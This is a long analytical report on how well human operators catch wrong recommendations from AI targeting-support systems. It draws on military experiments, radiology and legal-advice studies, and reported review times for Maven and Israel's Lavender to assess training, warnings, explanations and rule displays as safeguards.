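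Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and teaching about AI made the cadets harder to mislead, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and were more sceptical of it. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the civilians clearly tended to agree. But neither AI background nor trust in AI significantly predicted who followed wrong advice once the regression controlled for the difference between the two groups.

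The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians got only 52% of the practice images right, and people who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's. A gap remains after adjusting for practice scores in the regression, but five images give only a crude measure of skill. The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries, took the survey in 2022, before three years of public exposure to chatbots, and were 43% men, compared with 72% of the cadets.

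Horowitz and Kahn justified testing the general public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect trained personnel to behave differently on this task. The cadets did behave differently, so this assumption now looks weak. It is equally uncertain whether cadets are representative of the people who operate an AI-DSS. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military, and mid- or late-career officers.

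Across all rounds, it hardly mattered to the cadets whether their adviser was an AI or a human. The description of its testing mattered more. They switched in 8.5% of trials when they were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when they were told that it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is generally sensible, but in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the cadets were responding to a claim about the adviser's quality that its performance didn't support. An operator who knows an AI-DSS only from its supplier's test results could make the same mistake.

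### A replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is much closer to an operator's job. The researchers replicated the interface and functions of a real AI-DSS for military targeting and used the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In the project plan, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assess intelligence from either AI or human analysts about a target. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because of concerns about the AI's limits and who would answer for its errors.

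Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from an AI. This difference was especially clear when the expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky reports that giving participants more detailed information eliminated it. The paper's abstract, reproduced in full in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, states only that features explaining the AI's output reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias, but he calls this a single study with clear limitations and wants others to examine when reliance on AI rises and falls.

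The comparison with human analysts limits what the study can show about automation bias. Suppose that 70% of the strikes of each kind in an experiment deserve approval, and that participants approve 90% of the strikes based on intelligence from human analysts and 80% of the strikes based on AI. Comparing the two approval rates would show aversion to the AI, even though participants approve too many strikes of both kinds. To rule out overreliance, researchers would need to know which strikes the participants should have rejected.

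Approving fewer AI recommendations doesn't by itself make operators better at checking them, because operators who distrust every recommendation equally are no better at telling wrong ones from right ones than operators who reject at random.

Aversion that grows with expected collateral damage could be more useful, because rules of engagement often restrict strikes that may harm civilians. Extra caution about those strikes should stop more forbidden strikes than permitted ones. But this caution depends on the damage estimate the operator sees. In version 3 of the vehicle example, that estimate is too low, so the operator has no reason to be especially careful.

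The effect of explanations is also hard to judge. An explanation that persuades reluctant operators to approve recommendations is an improvement if the recommendations are sound. In version 2, however, an explanation might accurately list the vehicle's thermal signature, its movements and an intercepted call. The operator could consider this evidence carefully, find it convincing and approve the strike with more confidence, still unaware of the overnight amendment. An explanation of why the software chose a target helps with a rule-dependent conflict only if it includes the rule.

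The finding of aversion seems to conflict with press reports that Israeli personnel approved some targets in Gaza in as little as 20 seconds, though Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. It is also possible that people who hesitate over a few scenarios in a study stop hesitating when they have a long queue of targets.

### Shoot or hold fire

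In August and September 2024, Dobos and colleagues had 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy play a gunner who operates a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away to protect teammates on a reconnaissance mission. An explicit rule allowed the cadets to open fire only on "positive identification of hostile intent". The briefing also said that civilians in the area carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not identify an enemy force.

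Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and either clicked to shoot or let the clip run out. In half the clips, someone with a rifle or a camera, wearing military or civilian clothes, came out of a cabin and approached a colleague. In the other half, a man or woman with a gun or a phone walked past a colleague. Some clips had no labels, and others had text labels imitating those of Athena AI, a commercial system that recognises objects in video. Some of these labels were wrong. The researchers counted shooting as correct if the person produced a rifle or gun, and holding fire as correct if the person produced a camera or phone.

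The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly. After the first 54 cadets, the researchers suspected that the footage was so clear that nobody needed a label. They darkened and blurred it for the other 27, but the labels still made no significant difference.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a longer report by the same team, gives the size of these effects. In the cabin clips, the object in the person's hand affected decisions far more than the label did. With clear footage, military clothing and an incorrect label, the team's model estimated a 94% chance of a correct decision when the person held a rifle and 32% when they held a camera. With blurred footage, the figures were 87% and 20%. According to the model, most cadets would have shot the person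 with the camera. The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape.

Here the cadets badly needed help, and correct labels should have provided it. But the statistical models estimate a single effect of labels across all the clips in a series, so they could fail to detect a benefit limited to the camera clips. If the labels really had no benefit in those clips, the cadets were wrong to ignore them, and the experiment is better evidence of too little reliance on AI than of good judgment.

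Only 27 people took part in the blurred round, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest amount of automation bias. In that round's cabin clips, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 87% with an incorrect label and 70% with no label, but even this difference of almost 18 percentage points was not statistically significant. The direction of the difference is also odd, since there is no obvious reason why a wrong label should help.

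The briefing had also told the cadets that the labels could be incorrect. Dobos and colleagues think this may have led some of them to ignore the labels entirely, though they suspect that people also trust their own eyes because they have relied on them all their lives. An armed force can give its operators the same warning before they use an AI-DSS. The experiment cannot show whether operators would still heed it after weeks of correct recommendations, because it used only 12 clips in a single session.

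### Rules the participants already knew

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, because in the harder ones an identifying feature was completely hidden and participants could not check the advice by eye. This is a reasonable way to identify a mistake in judgment, but it means their result applies to errors that anyone with the guide could see, like the visible conflicts in the vehicle example.

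The harder rounds look more like fact-dependent conflicts, since the decisive detail is missing from the screen. In the nine-country study, participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. They weren't necessarily wrong to switch, because someone without the relevant fact may have no better guide than the advice. But someone who relies on the advice to approve it isn't checking it independently.

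The Australian cadets knew their rule because the briefing stated it and the experiment showed them the Red Card, a pocket summary of the Australian Army's basic conditions for opening fire. Only three of the 81 said they had not been familiar with the card before that day. The cadets had to work out what someone was holding, but they already knew what to do once they had decided. The experiment therefore did not test Dobos and colleagues' example of over-reliance, in which a commander doesn't confirm that a suggestion fits the ROE.

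As reported, the Israeli experiments varied the source of the intelligence, the expected collateral damage and the amount of explanation, and measured how willing participants were to approve a strike. They did not compare participants who knew a rule with participants who didn't.

None of these experiments tested participants on a rule they did not know. The West Point result is encouraging because most cadets kept their own answer when the AI contradicted it. But in version 2 of the vehicle example, the operator and the AI would give the same answer because neither has information about the amendment, so the operator would have no reason to reject the recommendation.

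Other features of the West Point design probably make automation bias look rarer than it would be with a working AI-DSS. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which some researchers recommend as a remedy for anchoring. But an operator who has to approve or reject a recommendation normally sees it first. Kahn and colleagues also point out that the design could not detect errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to revise an answer without advice.

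The advice was also wrong in about half of the ten rounds of aircraft images, which is poor preparation for work where wrong recommendations are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), according to which people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If 2% of an AI-DSS's recommendations break the rules, an operator who handles 50 recommendations per shift will get one that breaks them per shift on average, and may get none for days.

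Deference may also come from the organisation. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, even if no individual operator is biased. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. The participants in the aircraft task all worked alone. They had no superior waiting for an answer, and they could not assume that another section had already checked the target.

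An experiment on rule-dependent conflicts would not be hard to design. Researchers could show every participant the same strike recommendations, half of them within 300 metres of a listed site, and tell only half the participants about a new rule that reserves strikes within that distance for a higher commander. If participants who don't know the rule still object more often to strikes inside the limit than outside it, the size of the difference would show how far ordinary caution makes up for not knowing the rule.

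To test conflicts that depend on facts, the researchers could tell all participants the rule but give only half of them a recent photograph of the building. They could also announce the rule a week in advance, among thirty other changes, to measure how many participants remember it when they need it. Secrecy need not prevent these tests, because the researchers could take their rules from the template by Cole and colleagues.

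## How much does it matter that the operator does not know the rules?

In the experiments on soldiers, researchers told participants which rule to apply. Better evidence on reviewers who lack the knowledge they need comes from studies of medicine and of people without legal training who ask AI about the law. In most of these studies, reviewers who know more reject far more wrong advice. But long experience does not always stop reviewers from accepting wrong advice, and even an experienced operator may not know the rules currently in force.

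### Three kinds of expertise

An operator can be an expert in the rules, the task or the AI-DSS. An expert in the rules knows what the current ROE and the law permit, and who can authorise a strike. An expert in the task can usually tell a missile launcher from a lorry in imagery. An expert in the AI-DSS knows where the software tends to fail.

Advice to armed forces about AI often concentrates on the software. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) want commanders to ask how well defined a system's purpose is, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how operators understand its output. In their example, a model that learned to find flooded buildings in images of Houston might do badly in Germany. An operator who knows this has a reason to doubt the model's labels in places unlike Houston. CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal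 operations sit examinations to qualify for their role. If the examination covers only the software, an operator could pass it without having read the rules of engagement.

People who know the rules can still miss other errors. The lawyer who drafted the overnight amendment would see the conflict in version 2 of the vehicle example at once, but might not notice that the software had mistaken a bus for a military vehicle. Similarly, imagery analysts may not know who can authorise a strike.

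These kinds of knowledge also go out of date at different speeds. The skill of reading images takes years of practice to learn and stays useful for years. Knowledge of the software lasts until an update changes how the software behaves. Knowledge of a particular rule can become outdated overnight if the rule changes, however well the operator remembers it.

### Doctors with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the supplied rating was correct, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%, so a test that used only correct advice would have shown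 little difference between them. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

The study probably overstates the harm. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the study included no comparison with radiologists reading without AI, so part of each drop may come from losing the help of correct ratings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a working product.

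In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented cases. Each report described the findings in words and gave an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was correct in one version of the case and wrong in the other. The residents didn't have to read images, but they did have to know what a doctor should do about the findings, which brings the experiment closer to a rule-dependent conflict.

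The ten early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. For the ten advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. In the cancer cases, the early-stage residents' figure fell from 92% to 48%, though each percentage comes from only 25 answers. On a scale of 1 to 5, the advanced residents' median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 when it was correct and 1 when it was wrong, while the early-stage residents' was 4 and 3. So the early-stage residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates, but often not enough to overrule them.

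These results give rough values for h, the chance of objecting to a bad recommendation, and f, the chance of objecting to a good one. If a right answer despite a wrong estimate counts as an objection, h was at least 45% for the early-stage residents and 89% for the advanced ones. If a wrong answer despite a correct estimate counts as a needless objection, f was about 23% and 9%, respectively. If 2% of recommendations conflict with the rules, as in the earlier table, reviewers like the early-stage residents would reduce the share of conflicts among approved recommendations to about 1.4%, and reviewers like the advanced residents would reduce it to about 0.2%. An approval from a reviewer with partial knowledge is therefore still somewhat informative.

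Experience made a similar difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), in which nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, the three least experienced readers were certain there was none in 63.3% of readings without AI, but in only 23.3% with it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 63.3% of readings both times. The software also raised the least experienced readers' detection rate for real aneurysms from 69% to 100%, so they would have missed some if they had been told to ignore it.

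Long experience did not stop readers of breast scans from missing more cancers when the AI missed them too. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the British NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader assessed 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. For the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share they detected fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these images. But with AI they cleared 39% of the healthy cases it had wrongly marked, compared with 21% without it.

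AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes this as a pilot study. All the readers worked without AI first, so something else that changed between the rounds may have contributed to the results. But the results are consistent with those of Kim and colleagues if expertise helps most when the software gives the expert something specific to examine. An expert can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but has no particular place to look when there is no mark.

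| Study and measure | Comparison | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: mammograms rated correctly | Correct AI advice → wrong AI advice | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: right next step | Correct AI advice → wrong AI advice | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |
| Kim and colleagues: certain that a false finding was not an aneurysm | No AI → wrong AI advice | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
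| Taib and colleagues: cancers found that the AI missed | No AI → AI without a mark | Not tested | 71% → 39% |

### From hospitals to rules of engagement

The lesson about missing marks may be the most useful one for targeting. An AI-DSS that highlights nearby protected sites will probably help operators avoid those sites, but it could also make them less likely to look for a site it has failed to highlight, such as the school in version 3.

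The advantage of seniority in medicine may not carry over to the ROE, because a senior radiologist relies on knowledge that builds up over a career and changes slowly. Long experience may even make matters worse if it makes an officer more confident in a rule that has since changed.

The participants in the medical studies also all had some relevant knowledge. Even the early-stage residents had learned some breast imaging, as their confidence ratings show. An operator who has never heard of the amendment in version 2 has no partial knowledge to make them uneasy, so the gap between informed and uninformed operators could be wider than the gap between senior and junior residents.

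People do not always act on what they know. Two radiologists in the study by Kim and colleagues said that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI had marked even if they doubted it. An operator who expects to have to justify every rejected target is under similar pressure, but giving in means approving a strike rather than ordering an unnecessary scan.

### Laypeople and legal advice

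People who ask a chatbot about a legal dispute are closer to the operator in version 2, because they usually know the facts but not the rule. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) collected answers to 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law from lawyers and from ChatGPT. They then asked members of the public to rate how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9. People who did not know the source rated the AI's answers 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. In a repeat with 78 new participants, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. When people knew the source, the difference was not statistically significant.

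In a third experiment, 110 people could tell the AI's answers from the lawyers' more often than chance would allow. The study did not test whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a different skill. One of its questions shows how hard that might have been. A man had received a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted this title and explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer inferred that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, under which the offence depends on whether an order is in force for that road. Both answers are fluent and sensible, and a reader who doesn't know traffic law has little basis for choosing between them.

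Few people report checking AI legal advice. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about such advice, found that 17.3% reported independently verifying it and 13.1% documented wrong or invented law. Some of the others may have checked without mentioning it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers are the least able to detect an AI's legal errors, and that they may find a wrong answer especially credible when it matches what they already believed about the law. An operator who believes an outdated rule is in much the same position when a recommendation fits that rule.

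AI can also be slow to apply a changed rule. In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel gave three chatbots 60 cases in Indian contract law (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026). The chatbots got 80% to 100% right on cases about how contracts are formed, but on ten cases about a 2018 reform and related developments, ChatGPT got 70% right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 in 31.7% of the 60 cases.

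The reform was years old, so John and colleagues suspect that the number of earlier judgments outweighed it, but their test cannot establish the cause. They also asked for a definite verdict in the role of a supreme court judge, which may have raised the confidence scores. Even so, an AI-DSS that learns from past approvals could confidently recommend a type of strike that commanders approved for months and have just prohibited.

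### When checking is hard

People follow advice more readily when it takes effort to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes this as people weighing the effort of checking against the benefits. In its experiments, people used explanations less and overrelied on the AI more often when the explanations were harder to understand. Overreliance fell when people were offered a larger bonus for doing the task properly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

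In version 1, checking means looking at the roof of the vehicle. In version 2 it means opening the latest ROE message and finding the right line, and in version 3 it may mean requesting a new image or calling someone who knows the area. If operators weigh costs and benefits, they will check when

q × L > c,

where q is the chance of a conflict as the operator estimates it, L is the harm that catching it would prevent, and c is the cost of checking. A unit can reduce c by putting the current ROE one click away. This helps an operator who suspects a conflict, but the operator in version 2 thinks they know the rule and puts q close to zero. Even a very cheap check then seems pointless, so the unit also has to give them a reason to suspect that something has changed.

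AI advice may reduce that suspicion further. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions. With its advice, correct answers fell from 27% to 9%, and "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%. Paying people for good answers raised these figures only to 16% and 8%. The drop in "I don't know" answers is worrying for targeting because an operator who realises they don't know the rule can refer the strike to someone who does.

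### Training and warnings

Training operators in the ROE is the most direct remedy for rule-dependent conflicts. It could also reinforce the basic rules that make visible conflicts obvious, but it would not help in version 3.

The medical evidence that training helps is encouraging but indirect. In the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, the advanced residents had about a tenth of the early-stage residents' odds of adopting the AI's wrong answer. The advanced residents had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, but they were also further into their careers, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the rotation. Training also cannot cover a rule that a commander issues after the course ends, so version 2 calls for a briefing at the start of the shift.

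Warnings that the AI makes mistakes are easier to give, but the results are mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 175 students sorted invented tissue samples by colour, and warning them about errors reduced how much they adopted the AI's bias. In *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton thesis with more than 900 participants, warnings like those on popular chatbots did not significantly reduce trust in legal advice. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports that a step meant to make physicians consider how much to trust the AI did not improve their diagnoses.

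A warning may work better when people can check the advice themselves. The students could see which colour predominated, whereas most people cannot tell whether a statute says what a chatbot claims. This is probably not the whole explanation, because *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites evidence that clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. A general warning could prompt an operator to look again at the vehicle's roof, but it wouldn't tell them that the ROE had changed.

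### Explanations

An explanation could expose any of the three kinds of conflict if it contained the right information. A box drawn around the red cross would help in version 1, as would a reference to the 300-metre rule in version 2. In version 3, giving the source and date of the label "barracks" might lead the operator to ask whether the label was still correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the recommendation, and that most explanations do not let them do so.

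The main objection is that a persuasive explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. Ghassemi, Xu, Daneshjou and others tested this in a study that MIT announced in August 2026 in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Primary care physicians and people without clinical training diagnosed skin lesions from images, with various kinds of AI help (Digital Health Insights, 2026). HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that explanations written by a language model raised people's confidence even when the model was wrong, and that people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing. The physicians resisted wrong advice better than the others, and did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

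Explanations may do more harm than good for beginners. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, found that misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Physicians may be vulnerable too. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, although the study's estimates are extremely imprecise.

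If an explanation is equally convincing whether the recommendation is right or wrong, it reduces correct objections as well as needless ones. An armed force that introduces explanations should measure whether operators still reject wrong recommendations.

### Showing the rule beside the recommendation

Displaying the amended rule next to the distance of 180 metres would let the operator see the conflict in version 2. It would help little in version 3, where the screen might correctly display the rule on schools beside a building labelled as a barracks. Showing the date when someone last confirmed the building's use would help more there.

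The display has to show the rule itself, because a summary can be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One described legal research tools that give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a real case that doesn't support it. A lawyer can find the problem by reading the case. An operator who sees "strike permitted under rule 42" likewise needs the text of rule 42, any line of amplification that reserves it for a higher commander, and the date of the message the rule comes from.

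Someone also has to make sure that the software selects the right rule. The results from John and colleagues suggest that a language model might confidently present an old version. Displaying an outdated rule would be worse than displaying none, because it would reassure an operator who might otherwise have asked. Even an accurate display could make operators less alert to rules it leaves out. The experienced mammogram readers seem to have become less alert to cancers that were not marked.

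### Asking for the operator's judgment first

Asking for the operator's judgment before showing the recommendation can help only with conflicts the operator can recognise. HospiMedica reports that people in the skin lesion study relied more on the AI if they saw explanations before making their own assessment, and that the results support interfaces in which users commit to a hypothesis first.

But agreement with the AI can still make people too confident. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms before seeing the AI's output. When they then changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their initial judgment. The study had no comparison group without AI. In version 2, an operator who has just written "permitted" would see the AI-DSS recommend the same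 strike, and would probably become more confident in the wrong answer.

A better question would ask the operator which rule governs the strike and when they last read it, with "I don't know" as an acceptable answer. Asking this before the AI's recommendation appears would identify operators who might not admit ignorance after seeing it, and the unit could refer those strikes to a higher command. An operator who wrongly believes they know the current rule would still answer confidently, but a supervisor could check the date. For version 3, the form would also have to ask how recent the information about the building is.

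### Planting known conflicts

An exercise with planted conflicts needs separate test cases for each kind of conflict, along with similar recommendations that are sound. When a conflict depends on a fact the operators lack, the exercise should give them a way to get that fact and test whether they ask for it, because without access they can only guess.

Researchers already test citation-checking software this way, by putting errors into legal briefs. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), the system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. Systems reliably detected invented cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misrepresented content. A test that planted only invented cases would therefore have overstated how well the software worked, and an exercise that planted only red crosses would similarly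 overstate how well a military unit checks recommendations.

Reliable estimates require many test cases. If operators catch eight of ten planted conflicts, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 49% to 94%. If they catch 80 of 100, it narrows to about 71% to 87%. A small unit would have to pool results across several exercises, and it should plant conflicts rarely enough that operators don't start expecting them. Exercises are also safer than live operations, where an operator could approve a planted recommendation and cause a real strike.

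Planted errors might teach operators as well as test them. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they check AI citations. Students who had come across several invented citations averaged 4.2 on a five-point scale, while those who had come across none averaged 2.8. The students reported their own behavior, and those who check more often may simply find more invented citations. Still, an operator who discovers they approved a forbidden strike in an exercise may be quicker to open the latest ROE message next time.

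### Losing the skill to check

Every remedy that relies on the operator's judgment assumes that this judgment will not decline. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff College, doubt that assumption in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They draw on Aristotle, who held that people acquire practical wisdom by exercising it. They argue that a commander who repeatedly defers to software forms a habit of deferring instead of getting better at deliberating, and that this can happen even when the software recommends better decisions than the commander would have made. They still consider it imprudent to routinely ignore AI tools that could improve decisions.

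Their argument is philosophical, and they did not measure any loss of skill. The radiologists in the study by Kim and colleagues had a related worry that the software promotes complacency, and they said that readers should make a deliberate effort to examine every artery anyway. Junior readers may be most at risk, because today's senior readers learned much of their skill before AI assistance was common, and it is uncertain whether people who train with the software from the start will become as good at overruling it.

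Regular practice without the AI-DSS could preserve operators' ability to read imagery and judge whether a strike is proportionate, but knowing the ROE also requires checking them for changes. An operator who looks up the rules for every strike will notice when they change, but one who leaves this to the software may lose the habit and would then miss the next amendment, even if their judgment was still good.

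## How much time do operators have, and what does haste cost?

Looking up the rules for every strike takes time, but armed forces seldom publish how long their operators spend on each recommendation. Most published figures cover staffing or output instead, such as the size of a targeting cell or the number of targets struck in a day. The best-known figure for review time, 20 seconds, comes from one unnamed Israeli officer, and the Israeli army disputes the account in which it appears.

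### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of the Maven Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, narrowing them to lawful ones, assigning those to firing units and shooting, first in simulations and later with live rounds at practice targets. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff.

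The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and Probasco does not define "performance". If it means speed or the number of targets handled, a cell could match the 2003 cell and still let more forbidden strikes through. Kahn and colleagues cite the same work for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the ratio of 2,000 to 20 compares numbers of people, not time.

Army leaders hope Maven will let units make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If the same 20 people made all of them, each decision would get 1.2 person-minutes. Some targets are easy to dismiss at a glance, but for many of the others, that is too little time to open the latest ROE message and find the right line.

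### A thousand targets in a day

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a research institute in Washington. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven. The total excludes any targets that staff reviewed and rejected. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions", which could be true however quickly they make them.

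An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, divides the 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per decision. This would be right only if the force decided on one target at a time. Several people can work in parallel, so person-minutes are a better measure. With 10 people on duty for the whole 24 hours, the sum is:

10 × 24 × 60 / 1,000 = 14.4 person-minutes per target

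The staffing is hypothetical, and staff had prepared many of the targets before the war, so the calculation does not estimate how long anyone actually spent on a review. With 100 people on duty, each target would get 144 minutes. The pace fell after the first day. The Trump administration put the total at 11,000 targets as the war entered its 32nd day, or about 350 a day, which would give the original hypothetical team 41 minutes for each.

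Preparing targets in advance doesn't guarantee a slower review. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which builds Maven, compared the war with the 2003 invasion of Iraq in an interview quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. He said that planning about 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 people six months in 2003, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. This is a supplier's claim about its own product, but if it is accurate and that person worked 12 hours a day, each target got about five minutes.

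The 14.4 minutes would have to cover everything people do for a target, including checking the ROE. The table gives invented times for the steps of that check.

| Step in an ROE check | Person-minutes (invented) |
|---|---|
| Find the current rule, with any amendments | 3 |
| Check the no-strike list around the target | 2 |
| Confirm which level of command may approve the strike | 2 |
| Ask a legal adviser (five minutes each for operator and lawyer) | 10 |
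| Total | 17 |

The total is over 14.4 minutes before anyone has looked at the imagery or the collateral damage estimate. If only one strike in five raises a question for a lawyer, the average falls to 9 minutes per strike, which leaves 5.4 minutes for everything else. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. If the team split its 14.4 minutes evenly between detection, nomination, prioritisation and approval, each stage would get 3.6 minutes.

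A unit can save some of this time without weakening the check by briefing operators on the current rules at the start of each shift. A thousand separate searches for the current rule would take 3,000 person-minutes, while a ten-minute briefing for ten people at the start of each of three shifts would take 300. The briefing would also reach operators who had no reason to search, but someone would have to repeat it whenever the rules changed during a shift.

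Dynamic targets are harder to check because they leave the least time. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (2024), an analysis from RUSI, a British defence research institute, notes that the ROE are often less strict for dynamic strikes. An operator in a hurry therefore also has to know which rules apply.

### Twenty seconds on Lavender

The program Lavender scores how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group, according to The Washington Post. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting systems in Gaza. According to a summary in Longreads (2024), one officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person Lavender had marked was male. The officer did "dozens of them every day" and felt they added nothing but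 a stamp of approval, according to the Guardian's account of the testimony, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The 20-second figure comes from one person's description of their own practice. A later article in +972 Magazine, which had published Abraham's report, attributes it to "intelligence officers", which makes the practice sound more widespread than the original testimony does.

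The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the account, telling the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's additional restrictions. An IDF spokesman quoted by Space War said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target. These statements describe required procedures. The response to the Guardian gives no review time, so it doesn't directly contradict the officer's account of what happened at one desk.

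The Washington Post's investigation, published in December 2024 and based on interviews with more than a dozen people, reports much longer times. Early in the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre around the clock. Many of the analysts had to vet recommendations from Lavender and from the Gospel, a system that proposes targets such as tunnels and rockets. Each recommendation could take from three minutes to five hours to vet.

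Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation for their view that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect, but it only partly supports them. One soldier told the newspaper that poorly trained soldiers had sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions, and another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. RUSI's analysis, written before the Post's investigation, notes that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims without access to the IDF's systems. Review times probably varied widely and were sometimes very short, but nobody outside the army knows how often.

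Two sources told the Post that the army also lowered its requirement for validating a Lavender prediction at the start of the war, from two pieces of human-derived intelligence to one. An officer who approved a target based on one piece would have broken the old rule but complied with the new one. A quick approval under permissive rules may therefore comply with the ROE, although it could still breach the IHL duty to take feasible precautions.

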